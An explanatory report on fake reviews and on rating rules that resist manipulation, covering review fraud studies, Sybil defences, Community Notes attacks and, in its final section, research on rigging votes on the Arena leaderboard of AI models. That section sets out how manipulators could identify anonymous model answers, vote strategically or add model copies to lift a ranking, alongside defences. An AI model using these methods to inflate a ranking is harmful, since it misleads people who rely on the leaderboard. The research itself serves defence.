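*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) estimates, from simulations based on data for these products, that fake reviews cost consumers about $0.24, or 1% of the median purchase price. The loss is modest partly because shoppers already distrust ratings and honest sellers cut their prices to compete. The paper also cites an online experiment that found a loss of $0.12 per dollar spent, but the experiment measured only the effect of misleading people and left out changes in price.

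Their simulations also suggest why Amazon might tolerate some fake reviews. It would lose a little revenue by eliminating them, even if shoppers noticed and trusted ratings more. This result depends on the model's assumptions and isn't evidence that Amazon deliberately allows fake reviews.

### Hotels with something to gain

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia to estimate manipulation without identifying which reviews were fake. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months.

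Mayzlin and colleagues checked whether the gap in reviews between the two sites was larger for hotels with more reason to cheat, because a gap alone could arise if the sites' users have different tastes. In an invented example, five-star reviews make up 35% of an independent hotel's total on TripAdvisor and 28% on Expedia, while a chain hotel has 30% and 28%. The gap is 7 points for the independent hotel and 2 for the chain, and a general difference between the sites can't explain the extra 5 points.

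They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimated that a hotel next door to an independent one with a small owner had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 37 five-star reviews and 30 one- and two-star reviews on the site.

The estimates assume that TripAdvisor's users don't like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. If they do, some of the extra praise is sincere. But that preference wouldn't easily explain the extra complaints about hotels next to independent ones, so the two results together are stronger evidence of manipulation than either alone.

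### Suspected fake reviews in 2026

Sellers can still find reviewers openly. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who use Facebook to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Specialised websites also coordinate paid reviewers or bots. In September 2026, Singapore's competition regulator accused one man of selling fake reviews to about 100 businesses. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), he allegedly used AI to write some of them, recruited people on Telegram to post others, and gave clients a dashboard for managing their ratings.

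The origin of suspicious reviews is often unclear. In February 2026, players noticed a burst of positive Steam reviews for the farming game *Starsand Island*. One content creator posted a list of about 100 accounts that he suspected were bots. PC Gamer's *'Please let us focus on making our game in peace' developer says* (2026) reports that many of the accounts had similar playing times and the same recently played games. The developer, Seed Sparkle Lab, denied responsibility and suggested that someone might be praising the game excessively to discredit it, but admitted it had no concrete evidence.

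The suspected reviews hardly affected the displayed percentage. The game had just over 1,700 reviews at the time, 91% of them positive. Without 100 fake positives, about 90% would have been positive. Later in February, Mein-MMO's *Entwickler einer neuen Lebenssimulation bitten auf Steam, mit ungewöhnlichen Reviews aufzuhören* (2026) reported that 87% of 2,591 reviews were positive. If Steam removed no reviews in between, roughly 79% of the newer ones were positive. The drop could have followed a burst of fake praise, but it could also reflect the bugs and expensive add-on that some players complained about.

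Sentinels of the Store, a group of Steam users, alleged that reviews of *LootBound* were paid for. The group's follow-up, *ArtDock Responds to LootBound Paid Review Investigation*, covers ArtDock's response and Valve's reply to the evidence the group had submitted. The allegation is not a finding by a court or regulator.

### Proof of purchase

Requiring a purchase makes false reviews more expensive. It also means the reviewer is no longer anonymous to the site, which can look for several accounts that use the same payment card. Honest reviewers lose their anonymity too, and people who bought the product elsewhere can't post a review.

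Requiring reviewers to have bought the product works poorly against refund deals, because paid reviewers on Amazon really did buy it and their reviews were labelled "Verified Purchase". The requirement also offers little protection when the product is free. PCGamesN's *Highguard's rocky release proves that Steam reviews aren't fit for purpose* argues that a $70 price deters most people from buying a game just to attack it, while anyone can install a free game, post a review and uninstall it within minutes. *Highguard*, a free game, received many negative reviews almost as soon as it launched. Among people who played for more than five hours on the first day, 78% of reviews were positive, although people who disliked the game were also less likely to play that long.

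### Graphs of who trusts whom

A site can also limit false accounts by asking members whom they trust. One method, maximum flow, treats each link between accounts as a pipe with a fixed capacity and calculates how much trust can flow from a chosen starting account to any other. Suppose honest members' links to an attacker have a total capacity of 3. He can open 1,000 accounts and connect them to one another with high-capacity links, but together they can receive at most 3 units of trust.

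Honest newcomers face the same limit. Someone who knows nobody on the site receives no trust, and people from a small or isolated community may receive little. Whoever chooses the starting account decides whose friends have an advantage. The site also needs a map of its members' relationships, which could be dangerous if it leaks.

Simply counting how many members vouch for a newcomer is a much weaker defence against false accounts. Douceur proved that if q members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who already has q accounts can admit any number of others. If the system requires three members, an attacker with three false accounts can add a thousand more.

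### Credentials for distinct people

Sites can ask each account to solve a computing puzzle, but a powerful computer can solve many. An attacker with 500 times the computing power of the weakest honest user can pass as at least 500 people. Making the puzzle harder doesn't help, because it would exclude the weakest honest users first. The site also has to test all accounts at the same time, or the attacker can reuse the same computer for each new account.

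Douceur concluded that large networks can't realistically prevent Sybil attacks without a trusted authority to certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of 90 papers on the problem either recommended certification or offered no solution.

A personhood credential certifies that its holder is a real person who has received only one. It need not reveal the person's name to the sites that accept it. In one design, an issuer first checks a person's passport or scans her iris to make sure she hasn't already enrolled. When she joins a review site, her phone uses the credential to produce a code for that site. If she tries to open a second account there, her phone produces the same code, so the site can reject the account. Another site would receive a different code, so the two sites can't match her accounts.

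The issuer still has to identify people when they enrol. Checking passports excludes people who don't have one, and scanning irises collects sensitive information about people's bodies. If the issuer wrongly rejects someone, that person may lose access to many sites at once, and a corrupt issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. People can also sell or lend their credentials. Even a perfect system wouldn't stop refund deals, because each paid reviewer is a distinct person with a valid credential.

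### The law on fake reviews

A US Federal Trade Commission rule on reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. According to Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance*, it bans businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. It also bans rewards that depend on the review being positive or negative, so offering a refund only for five stars breaks the rule even if the buyer loves the product. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, so 100 such offers could in principle cost a seller about $5.3 million.

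The FTC first used the rule publicly in December 2025, when it sent warning letters to nearly a dozen companies. In October 2026 it sued Digital Forensics, which offered help to victims of sexual blackmail. According to Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026), the FTC alleges that employees and paid outsiders wrote fake reviews. Some of the outsiders were allegedly rideshare drivers who photographed the company's paperwork in different places to make it look as though customers there had received its services.

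The rule is harder to use when nobody knows who wrote the reviews. In a second case that month, the FTC accused GovAssist of pointing customers to fabricated reviews on another site. The rule's provisions on fake reviews cover only those who wrote, created, bought or sold them, and the FTC didn't identify those people in its complaint. It didn't allege a breach of the rule, and relied instead on the general ban on deceptive business practices. Both cases were still allegations when Legal 500 described them in November 2026.

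Since May 2022, the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has also banned businesses from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews. A business may not claim that its reviews come from real customers unless it takes reasonable steps to check, and it must tell consumers whether and how it checks. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement.

In April 2025, the United Kingdom specifically banned fake reviews, paid reviews without clear labels, misleading star ratings and the hiding of negative reviews. Businesses must also take reasonable steps to keep fake reviews off their platforms. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine businesses up to 10% of their global turnover without going to court. Mondaq's *CMA Steps Up Enforcement On Fake And Misleading Reviews* (2026) reports that the CMA checked the websites of more than 100 businesses in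 July 2025 and found that over half might be breaking the law.

In March 2026 the CMA opened five investigations into reviews, but it had not reached any findings. According to *CMA Targets Fake Online Reviews In Expanding Consumer Enforcement Programme* (Readings, 2026), the CMA was investigating whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews, and whether the food company Pasta Evangelists offered undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews. The other cases concern ratings on the food delivery service Just Eat and one-star reviews missing from the car marketplace Autotrader, whose reviews the company Feefo moderated.

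Cochrane (2026) reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that by October 2026, the CMA had settled seven consumer cases since April and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines. Those totals cover all its consumer enforcement, including parking and travel cases, so they are a poor guide to how much businesses are fined for fake reviews.

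## Aggregation rules that resist misreporting

Checking that every account belongs to a different person doesn't stop real people from exaggerating or following a seller's instructions. A site can also change its aggregation rule so that false reports have less effect. It can ignore extreme ratings, give more weight to raters with a good record, look for agreement between people who usually disagree, or pay for informative answers.

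### Medians and phantom votes

The café's median resists exaggeration because a rater who finds the result too high has already given a score below it, so lowering her score further doesn't change the median. Moulin proved in 1980 which rules have this property when opinions lie on a line. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) explain in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that the site can add fixed ballots, called phantom votes, to the real ones and take the median of them all. The result is strategyproof wherever the site puts the phantom votes. Both guarantees hold only if each person prefers scores closer to their favourite.

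The position of the phantom votes determines how much a minority counts. In the earlier example, three of the ten players rating a game dragged the mean down by exaggerating. If the site adds eleven phantom votes at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, the median of the 21 numbers is 7 both before and after those three exaggerate. It's also 7 if seven players give 10 and three give 0, while the plain median would be 10. Jennings and colleagues show that evenly spaced phantom votes produce the only strategyproof rule that is proportional in this way.

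All these rules lose information about how strongly people feel. Suppose 51 diners rate a restaurant 6 out of 10, while 49 got food poisoning and rate it 0. The plain median is 6. Adding evenly spaced phantom votes lowers the median to 5.1, but it would also be 5.1 if the 49 had rated the restaurant 4. A rule that gave the poisoned diners extra influence for their 0 would give the same influence to anyone who pretended to be that angry.

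A trimmed mean keeps more of this information. It discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, which limits the damage from a few extreme scores. But it isn't strategyproof. Without the café's highest and lowest scores, the mean of the other three is 3.33, and the rater who thinks the café deserves 4 can raise that to 3.67 by reporting 5.

### Questions with several dimensions

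Moulin's result applies to choices along a single scale. If people are deciding how much sport, politics and local news a feed should contain, there is no single scale on which to find the middle person.

One substitute is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's preferred point. Each voter in effect pulls the result towards her own position with the same force, but she can still gain by misreporting that position. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three voters, in which one misreports to change the direction of her pull and bring the result closer to what she wants. Her honest report leaves the result almost 1.15 times as far from her target as her best misreport does. In other arrangements the possible gain has no upper limit.

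The geometric median stops a colluding minority from moving the result arbitrarily far. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that the gain from misreporting is limited when there are many voters and their reports are independent draws from a suitably smooth distribution. Independence is least plausible where manipulation is most likely, because campaigners coordinate. The researchers warn of a vicious cycle in which voters exaggerate their position on the most polarised question, others exaggerate in response, and the remaining questions hardly affect the result.

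Taking a separate median for each question is strategyproof if what a person wants on one question doesn't depend on the others. But it can produce absurd results. If three residents each want to spend the whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero.

### Influence earned by a good record

A median also needs enough honest people to rate each item, and many items have very few raters. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami propose a method that works without any assumption about the share of honest raters.

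Suppose a site predicts that Tara will give a film 6 out of 10, and changes this to 7 after Raj rates the film. If Tara later gives it 8, Raj's rating made the prediction better and he earns influence over her future recommendations. If she gives it 4, he loses some. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter restricts the harm his next rating can do to

(the total good his earlier ratings did, minus any harm) + c ÷ n,

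where n is the number of fake accounts the site wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will tolerate. If c is 10 and n is 1,000, each account starts with an allowance of 0.01, and a thousand fake accounts can add at most 10 units of prediction error across all items. An attacker can build up a good record and then exploit it, but only by first improving Tara's recommendations by as much as he later spoils them.

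This protection requires the site to ignore much of what honest newcomers report until they have proved themselves. The information lost from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of n ÷ c, so protecting against 10,000 accounts instead of 100 roughly doubles the loss when c is 1. Resnick and Sami prove that no equally robust method can avoid a loss of this order. A system that had to withstand unlimited fake accounts would have to discard all the information from honest raters.

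The bound also covers only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker may be able to distort the algorithm's later predictions. Resnick and Sami consider this a more serious danger for recommenders than for prediction markets, because recommendation formulas are often well known.

People with unusual tastes can earn influence under this method if the site calculates influence separately for each user. A lover of obscure jazz earns influence over other jazz fans even if pop fans find her ratings useless. If the site judges everyone by how well they predict the average user, she loses influence by rating honestly. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* addresses this problem for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible preferences.

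### Trust passed on by other users

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, scores an account by who trusts it. An imaginary walker starts at an account the site already trusts, repeatedly moves to a random account that the current one trusts, and occasionally returns to the start. An account's score is the share of time the walker spends there. The walker never reaches fake accounts that are trusted only by one another, so they score zero.

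EigenTrust works as long as the trusted accounts choose carefully which accounts to trust. In *Solidago*, Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) object that it doesn't limit the influence of any single account. If a popular member sells her account, the new owner can pass a lot of trust to fake accounts.

They designed an alternative for Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and report which should be recommended more widely. Members with an email address from a domain that makes it hard to get several, such as the World Health Organization's, start with a trust of 1. Everyone else starts at 0 and gains trust when other members vouch for them:

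trust = starting trust + 0.8 × the sum, over everyone who vouches for the member, of (that person's trust ÷ (5 + the number of people they vouch for)), up to a maximum of 1.

A vouch from a fully trusted member who vouches for nobody else is worth 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.13. If she vouches for 1,000 fake accounts, they get about 0.0008 each. The fakes can vouch for one another, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one member's vouches cannot add more than four times her own trust to the system.

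Tournesol gives members without trust a small vote. On each video, the extra voting rights it hands out can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the raters' total trust. If that total is 20, members with little or no trust share at most 4 extra votes, however many of them there are.

The site then combines the scores with a method based on *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022). In its simplest form, the result is the number z that minimises

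z² ÷ 2L + the sum of |z − x| over all raters' scores x.

The second part alone would give the ordinary median. The first part pulls the result towards 0, the default for an unrated video, and the pull weakens as L grows. Allouah and colleagues prove that one voter cannot move the result by more than L. Tournesol sets L to 0.1, so ten dishonest members with full voting rights can move a video's score by at most 1. With an ordinary mean or median, a single dishonest member could set the score of a video nobody else had rated.

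The same cap limits the influence of honest raters. If five fully trusted members all think a video deserves a score of 2, they can raise it only to 0.5, and it would take 20 such members to reach 2. In simulations, Hoang and colleagues found that a small L helped when many users were untrustworthy, while a larger L was more accurate when most were honest.

The September 2024 version of their paper reports that Tournesol had handled more than 190,000 comparisons by over 10,000 active users. This is good evidence that the system can run on a real website, but it doesn't show how well the system would withstand a determined attack. Tournesol also favours people with the right employer or friends. It gives private ratings half weight, which particularly disadvantages people who keep their ratings private because they fear retaliation.

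### Agreement between opposing camps on Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, uses Community Notes to attach corrections and context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), X used a simple majority rule until 28 February 2022, then switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which selects notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree.

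The algorithm predicts each rating with the formula

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- iᵤ is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side.
- iₙ, the note's intercept, is the support left over once the other terms have explained what they can.

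The algorithm uses a method called matrix factorisation to find the values that best fit all the ratings, and people who rate the same notes alike end up close together. Nobody labels the raters as left-wing or right-wing. X normally shows a note only if its intercept is above 0.40.

For a single note, this amounts to drawing a line through a graph of raters' viewpoints and their ratings. The slope is fₙ, and the line's height at the neutral viewpoint, minus μ and iᵤ, is the intercept. Suppose the two camps sit at −0.5 and +0.5, and μ and iᵤ add up to 0.3 for everyone:

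| | Camp at −0.5 | Camp at +0.5 | Helpful ratings overall | Height in the middle | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 find it helpful | 0 of 10 find it helpful | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 40 of 50 find it helpful | 40 of 50 find it helpful | 80% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

X would show Note B but not Note A, although A has more support. Another thousand supporters from the first camp wouldn't help A. The real algorithm also penalises large values, more heavily for the intercept than for the viewpoint terms, so it tends to attribute support to shared viewpoints when it can.

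The protection depends on the algorithm placing raters correctly. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X uses only one viewpoint scale to avoid overfitting (mistaking accidental patterns in the data for real ones). That scale usually corresponds to politics. If a religious minority disagrees with both political camps, the scale can't represent its viewpoint, and the formula may treat its objections as noise.

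### How a few accounts can fake agreement

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaming Consensus* how an attacker could exploit the way the algorithm sorts users into camps. Some of the attacker's accounts first rate ordinary notes as left-wing users would, and others as right-wing users would. Once the algorithm has placed them in different camps, they all rate the target note as helpful.

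The researchers tested the first step by simulating 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes. A small model predicted from a note's text how each camp would respond, and the accounts ended up covering most of the viewpoint scale. For the second step, they took real notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many extra ratings would lift each one above 0.40. Fewer than ten were enough for up to 10.7% of notes with below-median intercepts, and for up to 31.6% of all notes below the threshold. No note that the algorithm had already classed as unhelpful could be lifted above 0.40 with fewer than ten extra ratings.

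Ten accounts would cost about $30 a month in phone plans, plus 50 cents' worth of time to rate the target note. That estimate leaves out the work of building a rating history, and it covers only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. The four-rating rule does little against this attack, because the attacker's accounts are already on both sides.

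A rater can even help a note appear by falsely rating it "not helpful". Suppose everyone who has rated a note sits near −0.5 and finds it helpful. If someone at −1 then rates it "not helpful", the best-fitting line climbs steeply from −1 to −0.5 and keeps rising, which raises its height in the middle. A rater at −1 who wants the note to appear may therefore do best by rejecting it. Selvam and colleagues consider this undesirable, and it shows that the rule isn't strategyproof.

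X has since added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings it asked people for. An attacker can't choose which notes his accounts will be asked to rate. If X asked 1% of raters about each note, he would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to roughly $3,000. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes, so they knew the system unusually well, but they calculated the hundredfold increase from a cost model rather than measuring it in real attacks.

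### Suppressing notes, and raters who disagree

Hiding a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one, because a note needs support from both sides. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. When about 20% of raters rejected every helpful note from one side, the algorithm published none of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to their politics, dishonest raters making up as little as 5% of the total could suppress at least 90% of the notes they targeted.

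These percentages are less alarming for a system as large as X's. X's published data covered about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 people if they were as active as everyone else. The danger is greater on a new or small system. Meta's version had about 70,000 users in its early months, and 5% of them would be 3,500 people.

Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm also typically left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished at realistic numbers of ratings per note. It left only 1.3% unpublished when 2,000 simulated raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, so too few ratings seem to be a large part of the problem.

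A filter meant to catch bad raters creates a further risk for sincere minorities. It removes people unless at least two-thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's verdicts, so it can't distinguish an honest expert who often disagrees with both camps from a saboteur. Truong and colleagues found that the filter worked well against a few saboteurs but failed when about 12% of raters indiscriminately rejected helpful notes, because those raters had shifted the verdicts the filter relies on.

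### Paying for informative reports

The other rules reduce the effect a false report can have. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) instead proposes peer prediction, which pays people for reports that help predict what someone else will report.

Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. Diners enjoy 80% of meals at a good one and 20% at a bad one. If Ana enjoys her meal, the restaurant is probably good, and the chance that the next diner enjoys his is

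0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Suppose a site asks Ana whether she enjoyed a restaurant meal. If she did, the chance that the next diner will enjoy his is 0.68. If she didn't, the chance is 0.32. The site uses her report to choose one of these two predictions, q, and pays her 1 − (y − q)² dollars, where y is 1 if the next diner reports enjoying his meal and 0 if he doesn't. If Ana enjoyed her meal and the next diner is honest, she expects 78 cents for telling the truth and 65 cents for lying.

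Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. But it is also an equilibrium for every diner to always report enjoying the meal. Each diner then earns 90 cents, which is more than they earn when everyone is honest, and anyone who deviates alone earns less. The site learns nothing about the meals from these reports.

The Bayesian truth serum, from Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), doesn't require the site to know these probabilities. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores

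ln(share of people who gave it ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. If 30% of people answer "yes" and the average prediction was 20%, "yes" scores 0.41 and "no" scores about −0.13. People also earn points for accurate predictions. The method relies on the tendency of people who hold an opinion to expect it to be more common than others do, so they should expect their own honest answer to be surprisingly popular. The proof assumes a large group whose members started with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have experienced. Here too, other equilibria exist in which the answers carry no information.

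Experiments give mixed support. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had online participants play a repeated peer-prediction game. Many learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, whereas most stayed truthful when their pay didn't depend on matching reports. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists and told some of them that a truth-serum score would determine a donation to charity. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. This result is encouraging for sensitive questions that people answer once and without coordinating, but simply being told that honesty would increase the donation may have caused the difference.

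Payments must also reward honesty by more than the rater could gain elsewhere by lying. Telling the truth earns Ana 13 cents more than lying for each dollar on offer. The Amazon sellers who bought reviews refunded products worth $33 on average, so a site would have to multiply its payments by about 250 to outbid them.

### Ten coordinated raters among a hundred

Suppose 90 diners rate a restaurant honestly, with 30 each giving it 6, 7 and 8 out of 10. Ten friends of a rival then give it 0.

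| Rule | 90 honest diners | With the ten added | Only the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Mean without the top and bottom tenth | 7.0 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Median | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Median with evenly spaced phantom votes | 6.7 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Limited-influence median (L = 0.1, default score 5) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The plain median works well until the honest diners are gone, and then only the limited-influence rule offers much protection. With phantom votes, the ten gain nothing by exaggerating, but their votes still lower the score by 0.7.

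Under the influence limiter, if c is 1 and n is 100, ten new accounts can do at most 0.1 units of damage in total, but ten with good records can do more. Peer prediction leaves all ten reports in the average but penalizes each liar. When one rater in ten belongs to the group, a lie costs about 9 cents per dollar on offer instead of 13, because the liars' reports are sometimes checked against each other. The truth serum may even reward the liars, since ten coordinated answers can make a rare opinion surprisingly common.

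A Community Note that 34 of 45 honest raters in each camp find helpful has an intercept of 0.46 in the simplified version above. If five members of the group pose as left-wing and five as right-wing, and all ten reject the note, its intercept falls to 0.38 and the note disappears.

Suppose instead that the ten diners who gave the restaurant 0 are wheelchair users who couldn't get through the door. Every number in the table stays the same. The median doesn't reflect their ratings, while phantom votes let them lower the score by exactly as much as the rival's friends did. An influence limiter that evaluates them by the average diner's enjoyment will lead the site to ignore them, but one that calculates influence separately for each user can still convey their warning to other wheelchair users. Peer prediction would pay them more for claiming to have enjoyed the meal, because they know that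 most other diners did.

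## Votes on public rankings of AI models

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the best-known website that ranks AI models by public vote. It uses the Bradley–Terry statistical model to combine the votes, giving each AI model a strength score based on pairwise comparisons. Unlike the median or the influence limiter, this method offers little protection against voters who want a particular result.

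On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two randomly chosen, anonymous AI models. After she votes for the better answer or declares a tie, the site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, people can vote as often as they like, but votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking.

A high rank can bring a developer publicity, customers and investment. People who bet on the ranking also have a reason to manipulate it, as with the Spotify chart. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) describes a bet that depended on Arena's ranking, and DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* reports about $1.95 million in trading on that month's markets across two venues.

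### From votes to scores

If a and b are the strength scores of models A and B, the Bradley–Terry formula is

probability that A beats B = exp(a) ÷ (exp(a) + exp(b)).

Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Arena then converts these scores to a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes between the two models, excluding ties, and a 400-point lead means winning about 91%.

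Because the software estimates all the scores together, a vote can change the scores of models that weren't in the match. Suppose models A and C have each won half of their matches against each other. Votes for C over model B raise C's score and lower B's. They also raise A's, because an even record against C now implies a higher score. A can therefore overtake B without playing a new match.

### A false second choice

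*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every candidate a voter ranks below it. The paper builds on a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that Bradley–Terry implicitly ranks candidates by their Borda count. For example, when every voter compares every pair once, a candidate's Borda points equal the number of comparisons it wins, and Bradley–Terry puts the candidates in the same order.

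Suppose three voters prefer A to B to C, and four prefer B to A to C.

| What the voters report | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| The three report A, C, B | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| The three report A, C, B and the four report B, C, A | 6 | 8 | 7 |

If everyone votes sincerely, B beats A by 11 points to 10. A's three supporters can make A win by 10 to 8 if they rank B last, although they think C is worse. If B's four supporters respond by ranking A last, B wins again, but C comes second even though all seven voters consider it the worst.

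The ballots in the second row could also be sincere. With only A and B in the ranking, B wins by four votes to three. Suppose A's developer then enters C, a slightly worse version of A, and everyone votes honestly. The three voters who like A's style rank A, C, B, and the other four rank B, A, C. A now wins by 10 points to 8.

### Simulated attacks on stored votes

Arena's voters see only two anonymous answers at a time, so a manipulator has to guess which models wrote them. In January 2025, two teams each ran simulations using about 1.7 million stored votes from the site and showed that anonymity might not be enough to prevent manipulation. Zhao and colleagues had already studied a similar attack on a smaller scale.

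In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated a manipulator who recognises his chosen model's answers 95% of the time and votes only when he thinks he has seen one. He needed 3,127 votes to lift the fifth-ranked model to first place, but had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast them because the model seldom came up. Lifting a model from 129th to 125th took only 381 votes, as low-ranked models usually had fewer votes to outweigh.

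Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested a strategy in which a manipulator votes in every match, including those without his model, for whichever result helps his model most. With 20,000 votes, his model rose about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when he manipulated only its own matches. That test assumed he always knew which models he was judging. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, two versions of the strategy raised his model about 5 and 3 places on average.

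Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, but tested more kinds of manipulation:

| Strategy | Limit in the simulation | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Casting whichever vote helps most, recalculated each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Casting votes by a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Adding copies of another model that make the favoured one look better | 10 copies | 15 places |
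| Choosing prompts that suit the favoured model | 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Adding models and choosing prompts | both limits | 45 places |

The maximum gains were unusual. Adding models typically moved the target model up one to seven places, and only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten when Fleisig and colleagues combined added models with chosen prompts. The easiest models to move tended to be just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores. Still, moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 false votes.

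Voters can manipulate a ranking without casting false votes, by choosing which prompts to use. One model rose from 38th to 23rd when the researchers added matches in Croatian, a language in which it did relatively well. A voter who prompts only in Croatian to raise that model's rank can always vote for the answer she thinks is better, so a check for dishonest votes would miss her.

All three studies used stored votes, and none tried to change a live ranking. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes a manipulator needs grows roughly in proportion to the total. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so manipulating 10% of them would take over 500,000 votes. Its coding and search rankings are closer in size to the set of votes Fleisig and colleagues tested, and are probably easier to change.

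### Making manipulation more expensive

Huang and colleagues reported the problem to Arena's developers in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on the rate of voting and a system for detecting malicious users. By January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests, which are meant to distinguish people from bots. Logins make it harder to vote from many false accounts, though they may also change how honest people use the site.

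The researchers estimated that an attack on a site without any defences would cost about $440. If the site rejected repeated prompts, each new prompt would add about $2.20, so the 206,000 prompts in their example would cost roughly $450,000. A rich manipulator could still pay that, or hire real people to vote.

A site can also look for voters whose choices are unusual, but a manipulator can blend in by following the published ranking whenever his own model isn't involved. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly altered ranking so that the site can detect anyone who copies it. With larger alterations, the site catches more manipulators but gives honest readers a less accurate ranking.

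Discarding surprising votes works less well. Min and colleagues discarded votes against any model that had more than a 70% chance of winning, and their manipulator still gained at least six places. The filter would also discard many honest votes. If one model gives the better answer 75% of the time, the filter would remove the 25% of honest votes that favor the other model.

Fleisig and colleagues propose changing the aggregation rule. In the simplest form of their proposal, a voter's first choice gets 1 point, her second gets ½ and her third gets ⅓. In the seven-voter example, B then wins by 5.5 to 5 if everyone votes sincerely, and the three voters who bury B can only force a tie at 5. Some evidence from real elections suggests that this rule helps. Research they cite found strategic voting much less effective in Nauru, which uses the rule, than in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda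 count for some elections.

They adapted the rule to Bradley–Terry by giving more weight to wins by strong models. In their best compromise, the largest gain from adding models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. Other possible defences are weighting each type of prompt equally, which would limit the effect of a flood of prompts in Croatian, and stopping people from skipping matches until their favourite appears.

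Outsiders can't easily judge how well Arena protects itself now. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, doesn't mention bots or vote fraud, and Arena's FAQ doesn't mention logins or bot checks. The defences from 2025 may still be in place, and Arena has good reason not to publish the details.

### Suspicious votes on live sites

In January 2025, Arena said it wasn't aware of any attempt to manipulate its ranking. That is weak evidence that nobody had tried, since a careful manipulator would avoid attracting attention.

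A Reddit user later claimed to have carried out a vote attack, but the claim is unverified. The operators responded that an attacker might not notice the site filtering out his votes. The pseudonymous writer gwern pointed out that the operators hadn't said they blocked this attack, despite having a detailed description of it.

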